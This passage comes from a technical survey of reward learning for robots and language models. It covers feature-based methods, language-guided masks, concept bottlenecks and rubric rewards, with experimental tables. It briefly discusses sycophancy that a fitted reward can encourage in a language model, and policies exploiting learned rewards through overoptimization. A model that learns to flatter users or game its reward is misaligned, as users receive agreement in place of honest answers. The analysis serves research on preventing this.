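P(ranking) = exp(−d(best, second)) / (exp(−d(best, second)) + exp(−d(best, worst)))

If the two distances are 1 and 2, the probability is 73 percent. Training changes the features to maximize the probability of people's actual rankings. In these experiments, it changed only the vision model's final linear layer, which has 32 outputs.

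RAPL uses optimal transport to measure the distance between two videos. Optimal transport matches the frames of one video with those of the other so that the weighted sum of the differences between matched frames is as small as possible. Suppose each video has two frames, each with half the weight. The robot's first frame differs from the expert's first by 0.1 and from the expert's second by 0.9, and the robot's second frame differs from them by 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. Matching the frames in order gives a sum of 0.15 and swapping them gives 0.85, so the distance is 0.15.

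RAPL uses the same calculation to compute the reward, so it has no reward head to train. As the robot practices, RAPL matches its video with the closest of several videos of preferred behavior. Each frame's reward is the negative of its share of the cost, so the rewards in the example are −0.05 and −0.10. The match ignores the order of the frames, so a video played backward would earn the same total.

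In two toy tasks, a simulated robot pushed objects to a goal. A simulated person wanted it to avoid a forbidden zone in the first task and to push two objects together in the second. With 150 rankings, robots trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about as often as those trained on the true reward, roughly 80 percent of the time in the first task and 60 percent in the second. A reward model trained directly on the same rankings was competitive here.

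The gap was much larger when a realistic simulated arm had to push objects together. RAPL reached about 70 percent success, while no other learned reward got much above 10 percent. Doubling the rankings from 150 to 300 improved direct training only slightly. With fewer rankings, RAPL's success rate dropped gradually, to about 65 percent with 100, 58 percent with 50 and 45 percent with 25. Tian and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image most influenced the features. These were mainly the objects and the goal for RAPL, but included the robot's arm and the background for the directly trained model.

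The two rewards differ more in success rate than in average rank correlation with the true reward, which was 0.59 for RAPL and 0.38 for direct training over 100 videos. Apparently, a moderately better reward can determine whether a robot learns the task at all.

### Twenty rankings on a real arm

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied RAPL to a real robot arm. The arm had learned three tasks from 100 demonstrations each, but it often touched the inside of a cup, crushed a bag of chips in the middle or picked up a fork by the tines, all of which the user disliked. For each task, the user ranked 20 sets of videos. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings and used it to generate 200 artificial ones for fine-tuning the robot's behavior. Collecting that many from a person takes about a day per task.

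The user judged the arm's behavior in 15 new arrangements of each task. The table gives the share judged good, rounded to the nearest tenth.

| Feedback used | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original behavior) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 20 rankings, direct reward model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 60 rankings, direct reward model | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 rankings, RAPL | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 rankings labeled by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

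The reported fivefold reduction in feedback compares RAPL's 20 rankings with 100 labeled by hand. The two score the same on average over the three tasks, although RAPL does worse on the fork task. With 15 trials per task, a difference of 0.1 amounts to one or two trials. Tian and colleagues did not test 40 or 60 hand-labeled rankings, which might have done as well as 100. Each RAPL ranking also orders three videos, which gives three pairwise comparisons, while the fine-tuning step works on pairs, so the hand-labeled rankings may each be a single pair. If so, RAPL used 60 pairwise comparisons against their 100. The comparison with a reward model trained directly on the same 20 rankings is cleaner. RAPL improved all three tasks, while direct training hardly helped.

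### What RAPL's advantage comes from

RAPL learns features first, but people only say which videos they prefer, as they would for an ordinary reward model. Since the questions are the same, its advantage has to come from using the answers in stages, first to shape the features and then, with the features fixed, to score behavior by comparing it with good examples.

Unlike SIRL, RAPL can learn features that are useless to a user with other preferences. Its rankings reflect one person's likes and dislikes, so φ only needs to keep what that person's reward depends on. Even a φ that output just one number, that person's true reward for each video, would get every ranking right.

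In simulation, RAPL also benefited from having 10 expert videos to match, which the directly trained reward model did not use. The videos can't explain the whole difference, because other pretrained vision models used the same videos and matching and still failed. But no experiment gave the direct learner equivalent information. Neither RAPL paper tested similarity questions, so it remains unclear whether SIRL's questions would have produced better features from the same effort.

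*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) reports a related experiment with the opposite outcome. The researchers trained rewards on videos of simulated robots with three different bodies pushing blocks into a goal zone, including many failed attempts, and tested the rewards on a robot with a fourth body. A reward model trained directly on 5,000 comparisons put 85 percent of test pairs in the right order. The other method first trained features on ranked triplets, then based the reward on distance from the goal. It ordered only 67 percent of pairs correctly despite using far more training data, and robots trained with this reward performed poorly.

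Mattson and colleagues suspect that the cause was either the many failed attempts in their data or their simpler distance, which compared features directly instead of using optimal transport. The form of the reward is a less likely cause, because when they kept a reward based on distance from a goal but trained it together with the features on comparisons, the result was nearly identical to the direct model's.

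## Using language to tell a robot which features matter

A person can tell a robot which features matter instead of leaving it to infer them from ranked videos or matched paths. For example, "Stay away from my laptop" names the object that matters and implies that the table and the wall do not. But an instruction contains little information about how to move, so the methods in this section combine language with demonstrations, corrections or comparisons. Some use words to select among things the robot already measures, some use them to define new features, and others feed them into a network that still learns its features and reward together.

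### Marking the relevant parts of the state

Masked IRL, the method of Hwang and colleagues, uses an instruction both to select inputs and to condition a jointly trained network. Its robot describes each situation with 19 numbers. Three give the position of the hand that holds the mug and nine its rotation, six give the positions of a person and a laptop, and one gives the height of the table. Training works as follows:

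1. A person demonstrates the task and adds an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop".
2. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, then marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). A correct mask here keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop and marks the other 13 numbers as irrelevant.
3. A reward network reads the state and the instruction. A single network serves all preferences, and the instruction changes how it scales and shifts each number.
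4. Training makes the demonstrations probable under the reward, as in ordinary IRL, and also penalizes the network if its reward changes when an irrelevant number changes.

The full loss is

L = L_IRL + λ × Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | instruction) − r(s | instruction)|

Here m_j is the mark for number j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise between 0 and 1 added only to number j. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

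Suppose every detour around the laptop also takes the mug closer to the person. A network could fit the demonstrations by rewarding closeness to the person. If shifting the person's position by half a meter changes the reward from 2.0 to 1.4, the penalty is the difference of 0.6 multiplied by λ. With λ at 10, the value used in simulation, this adds 6 to the loss. Shifting the laptop adds nothing, so the network can lower its loss by relying on the laptop instead.

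The mask shows which inputs matter but not which feature to compute from them, so the network still has to learn to compute the distance between two positions. The mask also can't block every shortcut. If the person always stands in the same spot, the network can reward closeness to that spot using only the hand's position, which has to stay unmasked, so demonstrations with different layouts are still necessary.

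### What the mask saves

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues trained on 40 preferences, fine-tuned on 30 new ones, and tested how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two unseen paths. Their main baseline used the same network, demonstrations and instructions but no masking loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of that loss well. The baseline needed up to 4.7 times as much data to match their method.

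They also tried the more obvious approach of setting irrelevant numbers to zero. This too worked better than the baseline with perfect masks, but it did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. If a wrong mask deletes an input, the network can't recover it, however many demonstrations it is trained on. The masking loss keeps the input available, so demonstrations that depend on it can outweigh the penalty.

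Two experts then recorded 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm, covering 50 preferences. For each test preference, the researchers selected the path with the highest learned reward from a recorded set and measured how far its true reward fell short of the best available. This shortfall was smaller than the baseline's by 59.4 percent with perfect masks and by 44.8 percent with GPT-4o's masks, so mask errors reduced the improvement by about a quarter. The robot did not have to plan new paths, which would give it more opportunities to exploit mistakes in the learned reward.

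### When the instruction is vague

People often give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" without saying from what, or just "Table". Masked IRL gives a second language model, GPT-5, the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. The model compares the two paths and uses the differences to rewrite the instruction. If the demonstration detours around the laptop, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop". When several interpretations fit, the model can return more than one.

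GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4 percent of the time. The effect on the masks was mixed:

| Instruction | Marked numbers that really mattered | Numbers that mattered and got marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Rewriting removed many false marks but did not reduce the number of relevant inputs that the mask missed. A false mark lets the network use an irrelevant input, as it could have without any mask, but when the mask misses a relevant input, the network is penalized for using something it needs.

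With rewritten instructions, Masked IRL picked the better path 21.4 percent more often than the baseline did with vague ones. This comparison somewhat favors Masked IRL, because Hwang and colleagues ran the rewriting five times and trained on the most accurate round, and because each preference concerned only one object. Their prompt also included geometric advice, such as that "away" from a low laptop means horizontal distance, so an engineer had already supplied some of the knowledge about features.

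A language model can also report how sure it is. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine spoken comments with physical pushes to adjust the weights of existing features. For each feature, a language model estimates whether the comment concerns it, how much its weight should change (μ), and how confident that estimate is. Under their assumptions, the best update to the weight of feature i is

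change in wᵢ = (ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ/uᵢ) / (1/vᵢ + 1/uᵢ)

where ΔΦᵢ is the change in the feature's total that the push caused. The variance vᵢ is large if the comment concerns the feature, and uᵢ is small if the language model is confident.

Suppose a push increases laptop distance by 0.5 and tilt by 0.3. Without language, and with both values of v at 1, the two weights rise by 0.5 and 0.3, so the robot learns to reward tilting the cup. If the person adds "Stay away from the laptop", the language model might suggest a change of 2 for laptop distance, with u at 1, and mark tilt as unaffected, which cuts tilt's v to 0.01. The laptop weight then rises by 1.25 and the tilt weight by about 0.003. A vaguer comment would have a larger u, so the push would count for more. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, combining language and pushes this way reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70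 percent compared with pushes alone and with simpler ways of combining the two signals.

### Treating silence as evidence

People also reveal what matters when they explain a choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the better of two mushrooms, each described by six known features such as color, smell and weight, and then to choose again for each feature separately. The loss gives equal weight to the overall choices and the feature choices. People also described in words which features had decided their choice, and the learner treated every feature they left out as irrelevant to that choice.

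The learner makes new training data by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the person's answer. In the mug example, path A has feature totals of (0.2, 0.1, 0) for height, laptop distance and tilt, and path B has (0.2, 0.8, 0.1). A person picks B "because it stays away from the laptop". Swapping tilt gives (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8, 0), and the second path still counts as preferred. The chosen path tilts more in the original pair and less in the new one, so tilt can't explain both choices. With five unmentioned features that all differ, one answer yields 31 extra pairs.

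However, what a person leaves out can be misleading. The person in this example may dislike tilt but mention only the laptop because it was enough to decide their answer. Both pairs then have the correct answer, but a weight of zero on tilt fits the two together best. Asking about tilt directly would reveal the dislike, which is a good reason to collect feature choices as well.

Peng and colleagues compared the full method with ordinary preferences and with versions that had only the feature choices or only the swaps. They simulated perfect answers for rewards that depended on one, three or all six features. The full method needed the fewest comparisons to find the best mushroom, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. Each part also helped on its own. The full method also beat ordinary preferences on a flight-booking task in which GPT-4 extracted the relevant features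 from descriptions people wrote, including messy ones such as "american or delta prefered".

In a study with 36 people, the full method again learned better rewards from the same number of comparisons. The 12 people who gave explanations did not take significantly longer than the 12 who only picked mushrooms. The 12 who answered feature questions without explaining did take longer, although they had less to do. The timing may therefore partly reflect differences between small groups. The researchers gave every participant a reward function to work from, so participants knew exactly which features mattered.

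This method uses language to select existing features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Swapping also requires features that can change independently. For example, a learner can't easily swap the toxicity of two paragraphs the way it can swap the weights of two mushrooms.

### Reasons in a jointly trained network

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a list of features. Its method, ReCouPLe, turns a person's stated reason into a direction in the feature space of a jointly trained network. It splits each path's features into a part along that direction and a remainder, then trains the first part to explain the person's choice. In the stricter version, the remainder must contribute equally to the rewards of both paths.

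They tested this with simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and the test reversed the colors. The stated reason was "the cube is larger". With two tasks, a network trained only on comparisons got 71 percent of the test pairs right. Also training it to recognize the stated reason made no difference on average. ReCouPLe got 87 percent right, but only 73 percent without the constraint on the remainder. Giving the network the reason had almost no effect unless training also stopped it from using everything else, much as Masked IRL depends on its penalty.

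With four tasks, the ordinary network improved to 86 percent and ReCouPLe's lead almost disappeared, presumably because the network learned from more varied tasks that color was a poor guide. The lead remained large when the robot worked from camera images. There, ReCouPLe averaged 98 percent across the four tasks and the ordinary network averaged 70 percent.

ReCouPLe did not need a reason for every comparison. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, its accuracy on the picking task fell from 82 to 78 percent, which was still above the 54 percent for a network trained on that task without reasons. However, computer programs generated all the choices and reasons, and the reasons were never wrong.

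### Letting people name the criteria

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a person who has watched two videos of a robot can name any criterion, such as speed or hygiene, and say which video is better on it. The model starts from a pretrained vision-language model and learns to answer questions such as "What is the score for speed?" The Bradley–Terry formula applies to each criterion separately. The words define what to measure, but they are only an input to a single network, which is trained on all the criteria together and has to learn each one from the comparisons.

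The method never learns how much each criterion counts. Instead, the robot's controller learns to produce behavior that matches a list of target scores, and a user chooses the targets later. Torne and colleagues compared this with a reward model trained on overall preferences, using the same kind of controller. Each method had 20 trials per task on a real arm:

| Task | Success with overall preferences | Success with separate criteria |
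|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 19% | 81% |

The overall-preference model received roughly as many answers as the other, except in the shorts task, where Torne and colleagues found it too expensive to collect as many. The bowl task inflates the average difference, because users can't request a particular bowl through a single overall score. Without that task, the averages are 39 percent for the overall-preference model and 73 percent for the other. People also gave each answer about 1.85 times faster with separate criteria, because they watched the two videos once and then judged them several times.

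We can learn more from these results about separating criteria than about free language. People wrote their own criteria only in the toast task, where they used 41 labels for about six underlying ideas. The other three tasks used predefined criteria. The simulations used no language, and each criterion had its own reward head. On a simulated task of rearranging objects, the controller succeeded 84 percent of the time with separate criteria and 79 percent with overall preferences, a difference within the margin of error. When the researchers averaged the separate scores and trained the controller by a different method, success fell to 18 percent, so much of the performance depends on how the controller uses the reward.

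### Editing the list of features

Language can also change φ itself. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (FLEX), a language model responds to each spoken correction with up to three edits. If the existing features don't cover the correction, it first adds one and writes the code to compute it. It then broadens features that are too specific, and finally removes those that no longer matter.

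For example, a robot starts with features for distance from its goal and from a fridge. A person says, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." FLEX adds distance from the stove, broadens it to all heat sources, and removes the fridge. The broadening step can choose only from properties listed for each object, such as "heat source" or "electronic", so someone has to supply suitable ones first.

The researchers compared FLEX with methods that could only add features or only remove them from a long list, and with a language model that rewrote the whole list at once. The table shows the reward each robot earned in small grid worlds, where 1 is the best possible and 0 the worst.

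| Edits needed | Add only | Remove only | Rewrite at once | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Broaden | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Remove | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and remove | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Each method does well on the edits it was built for, and these tests were designed around FLEX's three types of edit. The rewriting baseline is the most informative comparison because it could in principle make any edit. It used the same language model as FLEX but was much less consistent.

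In separate tests, FLEX made the wrong edit 8.6 percent of the time when adding a feature, 5.7 percent when broadening one and 3.8 percent when removing one. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one mistake. Removing features helps to repair mistakes. In one simulated sequence, a person wrongly tells the robot to go near a bowl, which later draws the coffee toward a laptop. The person says, "Wait, ignore the bowl now," and FLEX deletes the feature, which a method that can only add features could not do.

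Twelve people also typed their own corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on performance and on understanding their intent, although the researchers had again told them which preference to teach. FLEX relies on common sense to interpret corrections, so it works less well for unusual personal preferences. It also ignores information about weights. For example, "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" means that a feature the robot already has should get a larger weight, but with FLEX the robot has to learn that weight from the demonstrations.

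### Reusing features for new objects

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves both the features and the reward unchanged and uses language to decide which existing feature applies to a new object. A language model compares demonstrations with ordinary paths to infer the person's intent, such as keeping liquids away from water-sensitive objects. When the robot first meets a camera, the language model treats it as equivalent to a familiar laptop. The robot then computes its laptop-distance feature from the camera's position and applies that feature's existing weight. Objects unrelated to the intent count as distractors.

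A person's intent determines which objects count as equivalent. If someone packs a paintbrush for an art class, modeling clay is equivalent to it, but a toothbrush is not. Matching objects by appearance or word similarity gets such cases wrong. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects in total, GIFT picked the better of two paths more often than these methods, beating the next best method by 7 percent on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill, and by 20 percent on packing a backpack and filling a drawer.

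Amin and colleagues also had the same language model match objects without giving it the inferred intent. It then classified many relevant objects as distractors, so general knowledge about objects was not enough. But GIFT has no way to indicate that the intent is uncertain, and the language model may describe it too broadly or too narrowly. A person who demonstrates packing a paintbrush might want all their art supplies or only the ones for painting, and modeling clay belongs in the bag only in the first case.

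## Scoring language-model answers on named criteria

A robot needs traces, comparisons or new code before it can measure a new feature. With text, a developer can often ask a language model to rate an answer's factual correctness from 1 to 10. The rating is the feature value, and the plain-English question defines the feature. Features-first learning therefore takes little human effort for text, because people only have to supply the comparisons that set the weights.

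### From ratings to a reward

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, wrote 13 criteria for a good answer, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and enough detail, and added the answer's length as a fourteenth feature. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion, using a separate prompt for each.
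2. The method rescales the ratings so that every criterion has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training data.
3. Logistic regression fits the weights to people's choices. This is the Bradley–Terry model with frozen features and a linear reward head.

In one example, a user asks for some history of the Mona Lisa. Answer A places the painting in the Louvre and attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci. Answer B names an invented painter and dates the work to the late 18th century. The table shows three criteria, with GPT-3.5's rescaled ratings and the weights fitted to human choices.

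| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.909 | 0.859 | 0.258 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 1.901 | 1.901 | 0 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | 0.278 | 0.264 |

The last column adds up to 0.522, so A has a 63 percent chance of being preferred based on these three criteria. Adding the ratings for readability and attention to context raises this to 68 percent.

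The breakdown shows that A wins on helpfulness and factuality and that detail makes no difference. It also reveals an error, because B's factuality rating is above the average of 0 even though B gets both the painter and the century wrong. A developer who sees this error can try a better rater or a clearer prompt, whereas a standard reward model would output only a single number for each answer.

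### Tests against a standard reward model

Go and colleagues compared two uses of Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters. For the standard reward model, they added a reward head and trained the whole network on people's choices. For the compositional model, they left the network unchanged and used it only to rate answers. They also tested a second compositional model with GPT-3.5 as the rater. The choices came from two datasets, one of answers by AI assistants and one of Reddit replies.

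To measure agreement across training samples, they trained each kind of reward model twice, on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. A smaller language model then wrote up to 256 answers to each of 100 prompts. For each prompt, they took the answer the first reward model scored highest and compared the two models' scores for it. If the first model has learned quirks of its own training set, it will score that answer much higher than the second model does. The gap was much smaller for the compositional models, which gave consistent results with as few as 500 comparisons. These models have only 14 weights to fit, so they have little room to learn noise. Consistent scores can still be inaccurate, since a reward that measured only length would be perfectly consistent.

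The overoptimization test is a more direct check of accuracy. A large existing reward model, used as the "gold" standard, labeled the training comparisons that each method learned from. Picking the best of more and more answers always raises the learned score, and the test measures whether the gold score keeps rising too. A rank correlation of 1 between the two average scores means that the gold score keeps rising, and a correlation near 0 means that more selection doesn't consistently improve it.

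The table also shows a win rate. Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and the win rate is how often Claude 2 judged that answer better than a randomly chosen one.

| Reward model | Gold correlation, assistants | Gold correlation, Reddit | Win rate, assistants | Win rate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Criteria rated by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
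| Standard | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The gold model was an ordinary neural network, so a weighted sum of criteria was not guaranteed to match it. In many of the robot simulations, by contrast, the true reward had exactly the form the method assumed. The GPT-3.5 correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because cost limited that model to the best of 16 answers, which optimizes the reward less than choosing the best of 256 does. The fairest comparison is between the two models built on Flan-T5. The compositional one was much more robust on both datasets, but its win rate on Reddit was within the margin of error of the standard model's.

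Splitting quality into criteria explains only part of the benefit. When Flan-T5 rated only helpfulness, the win rate on assistant answers was 70.7 percent, about three-quarters of the way from the standard model to the full list. The win rate was 75.4 percent with six criteria and 74.2 percent with all 14, and these differences are within the margin of error. Most of the gain therefore came from using the language model's existing judgment instead of retraining it on about 10,000 comparisons. Go and colleagues suggest that the dataset may have been too small for the standard model. A reward model that others had trained on much more data had a win rate of 82.9 percent on assistant answers, about the same as the criteria rated by GPT-3.5.

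The fitted weights can be hard to interpret. Readability had a weight of 0.184 with GPT-3.5 as the rater and −0.120 with Flan-T5. Both sets of weights were fitted to choices from the same dataset, so the opposite signs don't reflect a difference in people's preferences. Most of the criteria are positively correlated, so, as with laptop distance and tilt, several sets of weights can predict the choices about equally well. The two raters' readability scores may also measure different things.

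### Discovering the criteria automatically

An engineer who writes criteria by hand may forget some, as can happen when writing features for robots. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) generate the list from the data instead. GPT-4o compares each of 1,000 preferred answers with five others and proposes five features that set it apart, such as "uses a first-person perspective". The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group and drops any that fit fewer than 5 percent of the answers. It then builds the final list one feature at a time, adding the one that most helps another language model predict the text of the answers.

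Bravansky and colleagues rated answers on the discovered features, then fitted weights as Go and colleagues did. They compared the results with those from the 14 hand-written features on the same two datasets.

| Features | Accuracy, assistants | Accuracy, Reddit | Win rate, assistants | Win rate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-written | 68.9% | 65.9% | 81% | 56.2% |
| 5 discovered | 63.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 65.1% |
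| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 65.8% | 82% | 68.5% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 67.9% | 80% | 55% |

Even 50 discovered features predict choices between assistant answers slightly less well than the hand-written list does. On Reddit, 14 discovered features predict as well as 14 hand-written ones, and 50 discovered features predict better. But the most accurate Reddit model had the lowest win rate, and the model that gave the most consistent scores across training samples used only five features. Bravansky and colleagues think the larger Reddit models could fit noise and spurious correlations. GPT-4 rated the features and GPT-4 Turbo judged the winners, so similar biases in the two models may also have raised the win rates.

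### Values or habits of the data?

Some of the discovered features clearly don't describe what people want. The list for assistant answers includes "lacks detailed descriptions of olive oil benefits", and the one for Reddit includes ending with a character that isn't a letter. These features appear because the method selects features by how well they help predict text. It uses human choices only afterward, when logistic regression sets the weights.

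A large weight doesn't show that readers value the criterion itself, either. For assistant answers, "is structured with clear, distinct sections" has the third-largest weight, 0.206. Readers may value sections because they make an answer easier to use, or the better answers in this dataset may have tended to have sections, perhaps because a model that knew more also wrote more. Both explanations produce the same weight. Telling them apart would require showing people the same content with and without sections and asking which version they prefer. If the preference for sections disappears, sections were only a sign of other qualities.

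A developer may not want to reinforce a preference even if it survives such a test. On Reddit, admitting incomplete knowledge has a weight of −0.115, while a playful tone has a weight of 0.159. Reddit readers may really prefer confident, playful answers, but a medical assistant trained on this reward would learn to hide uncertainty. Because the criterion has a name, a developer can find it and change its weight. An end-to-end reward model could learn to penalize uncertainty in the same way without anyone noticing.

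### Three ways to train one network

So far the language model that rates the answers has stayed fixed. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks that learn to measure named features, which they call concepts. One part of the network, g, predicts the concepts c from the input x. A second part, f, sees only those predictions and uses them to predict the target y. In a reward model, g would compute φ and f would be the reward head. The same network can be trained in three ways:

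- Independent training fits g to labeled concepts and fits f to the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when the network is in use.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions, so f can allow for g's mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j), where L_Y is the error on the target and L_j the error on concept j.

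The constant λ sets where training falls between this report's two strategies. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the network becomes an ordinary joint learner. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training, which learns the features first. Compositional preference models are also sequential in this sense, since they fit the head to a rater's imperfect scores.

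Koh and colleagues tested all three on two tasks. In one, the network graded the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. In the other, it identified 200 bird species from photographs using 112 concepts, such as wing color. In a variant of the bird task, each species appeared against one kind of background during training and a different kind in the test. The standard network had no concept labels.

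| Training | X-ray error (on a scale of 0–3) | Bird error | Bird error, backgrounds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

On the x-rays, fixing the concepts first did not reduce accuracy, and sequential training needed about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. The x-rays were a favorable case because radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the grade. For birds, the standard network was more accurate, and joint training closed most of the gap by adjusting the concepts to suit the task.

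When the backgrounds changed, all three concept-based networks did much better than the standard one, and the order of training made almost no difference. The information in the concept labels produced the improvement. Many bird species have black wings, so the training photographs showed black wings against many backgrounds, which made the background a poor guide to wing color.

The training order mattered more when people corrected the network. Replacing just two predicted concepts with a radiologist's readings cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, independent training gave the best results, because its f had learned from true concepts. But a jointly trained network with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when given correct concepts. Its outputs had drifted from the concepts they were named for, so the radiologist's readings did not match the kind of input f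 had learned to use.

Koh and colleagues also analyzed a simple case with k concepts and d inputs, in which every relationship is linear. With a large amount of data, the excess error of independent training, as a fraction of the standard model's, is at most

((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² is the noise in the target labels and σ_C² the noise in the concept labels. With three concepts, 100 inputs and target noise of 1, the fraction is at most 0.12 if the concept noise is 0.1, but 0.52 if the concept noise is also 1. Asking about features thus pays off most when people can judge them more reliably than they can judge the overall result.

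### Choosing which concepts to label

Labeling every concept in every comparison takes a lot of work, so Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use the reward model to select which labels to collect. One network predicts ten concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness and safety. A second sets their weights according to the prompt, so truthfulness can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. They train both networks jointly, giving concepts and preferences equal importance.

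In each round, the method picks the questions with the highest expected information gain, such as "Which of these two answers is more truthful?" It considers several versions of the model that fit the data so far. Suppose one version gives the first answer a 90 percent chance of being more truthful and another gives it 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, which is one bit of uncertainty, but each version has only 0.47 bits. A label would help decide between them, and the expected gain is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both versions gave 50 percent, the uncertainty would be just as large but the expected gain would be zero, because the label could not favor either version.

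This rule improved concept accuracy faster than picking questions at random. A simpler rule, picking the questions with the most uncertain predictions, had no clear benefit. Accuracy at predicting preferences was about the same under every rule, so better concepts made the reward easier to understand without making it more accurate.

The experiment is weak evidence about human preferences. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and Laguna and colleagues generated the preference labels as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts, so the list was guaranteed to include everything that determined the preference labels. The researchers compared ways of choosing labels but did not compare the model with an ordinary reward model.

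### A fixed rubric with fitted weights

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum of features, where the features are an answer's scores on the criteria. Some rubrics apply the same criteria to every prompt, so one can fit the weights to many comparisons. Others have new criteria for each prompt, so a language model or an expert usually has to set the weights as well.

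*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest fixed rubric of this kind. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, and used the 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Each of the three language models they tested scored candidate answers on the criteria and ranked the answers using the constitution as a guide. The researchers fitted the weights of a linear model to those rankings, then fine-tuned each language model on the answers with the highest rewards.

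One experiment compared language models trained on rubric rewards with language models trained on neural reward models. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers deliberately biased the preference labels toward gender stereotypes and gave the same labels to both kinds of reward model. As the bias in the labels grew, the language models trained on rubric rewards changed little, but those trained on neural rewards made more stereotyped recommendations, even for films, which were not part of the training.

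The rubric resisted the bias because no weight could directly favor the stereotype. One criterion measures whether a model treats men and women differently, but none measures which sex gets which job. For the same reason, the rubric would also miss a legitimate preference that no criterion covers.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them, was harder to keep out. For Gemma, one of the three models, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see the weight and reverse it. They measured the effect by asking for ratings of the same text after the user had said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings, including for types of text absent from the training data.

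To score sycophancy, the judge had to compare an answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, since agreement may be sincere. Reading a single answer is therefore not enough to measure some named features.

These are good results for control, but the training was a weak test of whether policies could exploit the reward. It selected from a fixed set of candidate answers, so the policies could not keep searching for new ways to score well. The experiments also used AI rankings, so they don't establish how well the 89 criteria predict human choices.

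### New criteria for every prompt

A fixed list of criteria cannot cover everything a particular request calls for. If a user asks for a summary without numbers, the most important criterion may be one that no other prompt needs. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 prompts. The model received several answers of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and gave each checklist item a weight from 0 to 100. A 72-billion-parameter language model then scored answers on each item, with help from small programs for exact requirements such as including a keyword.

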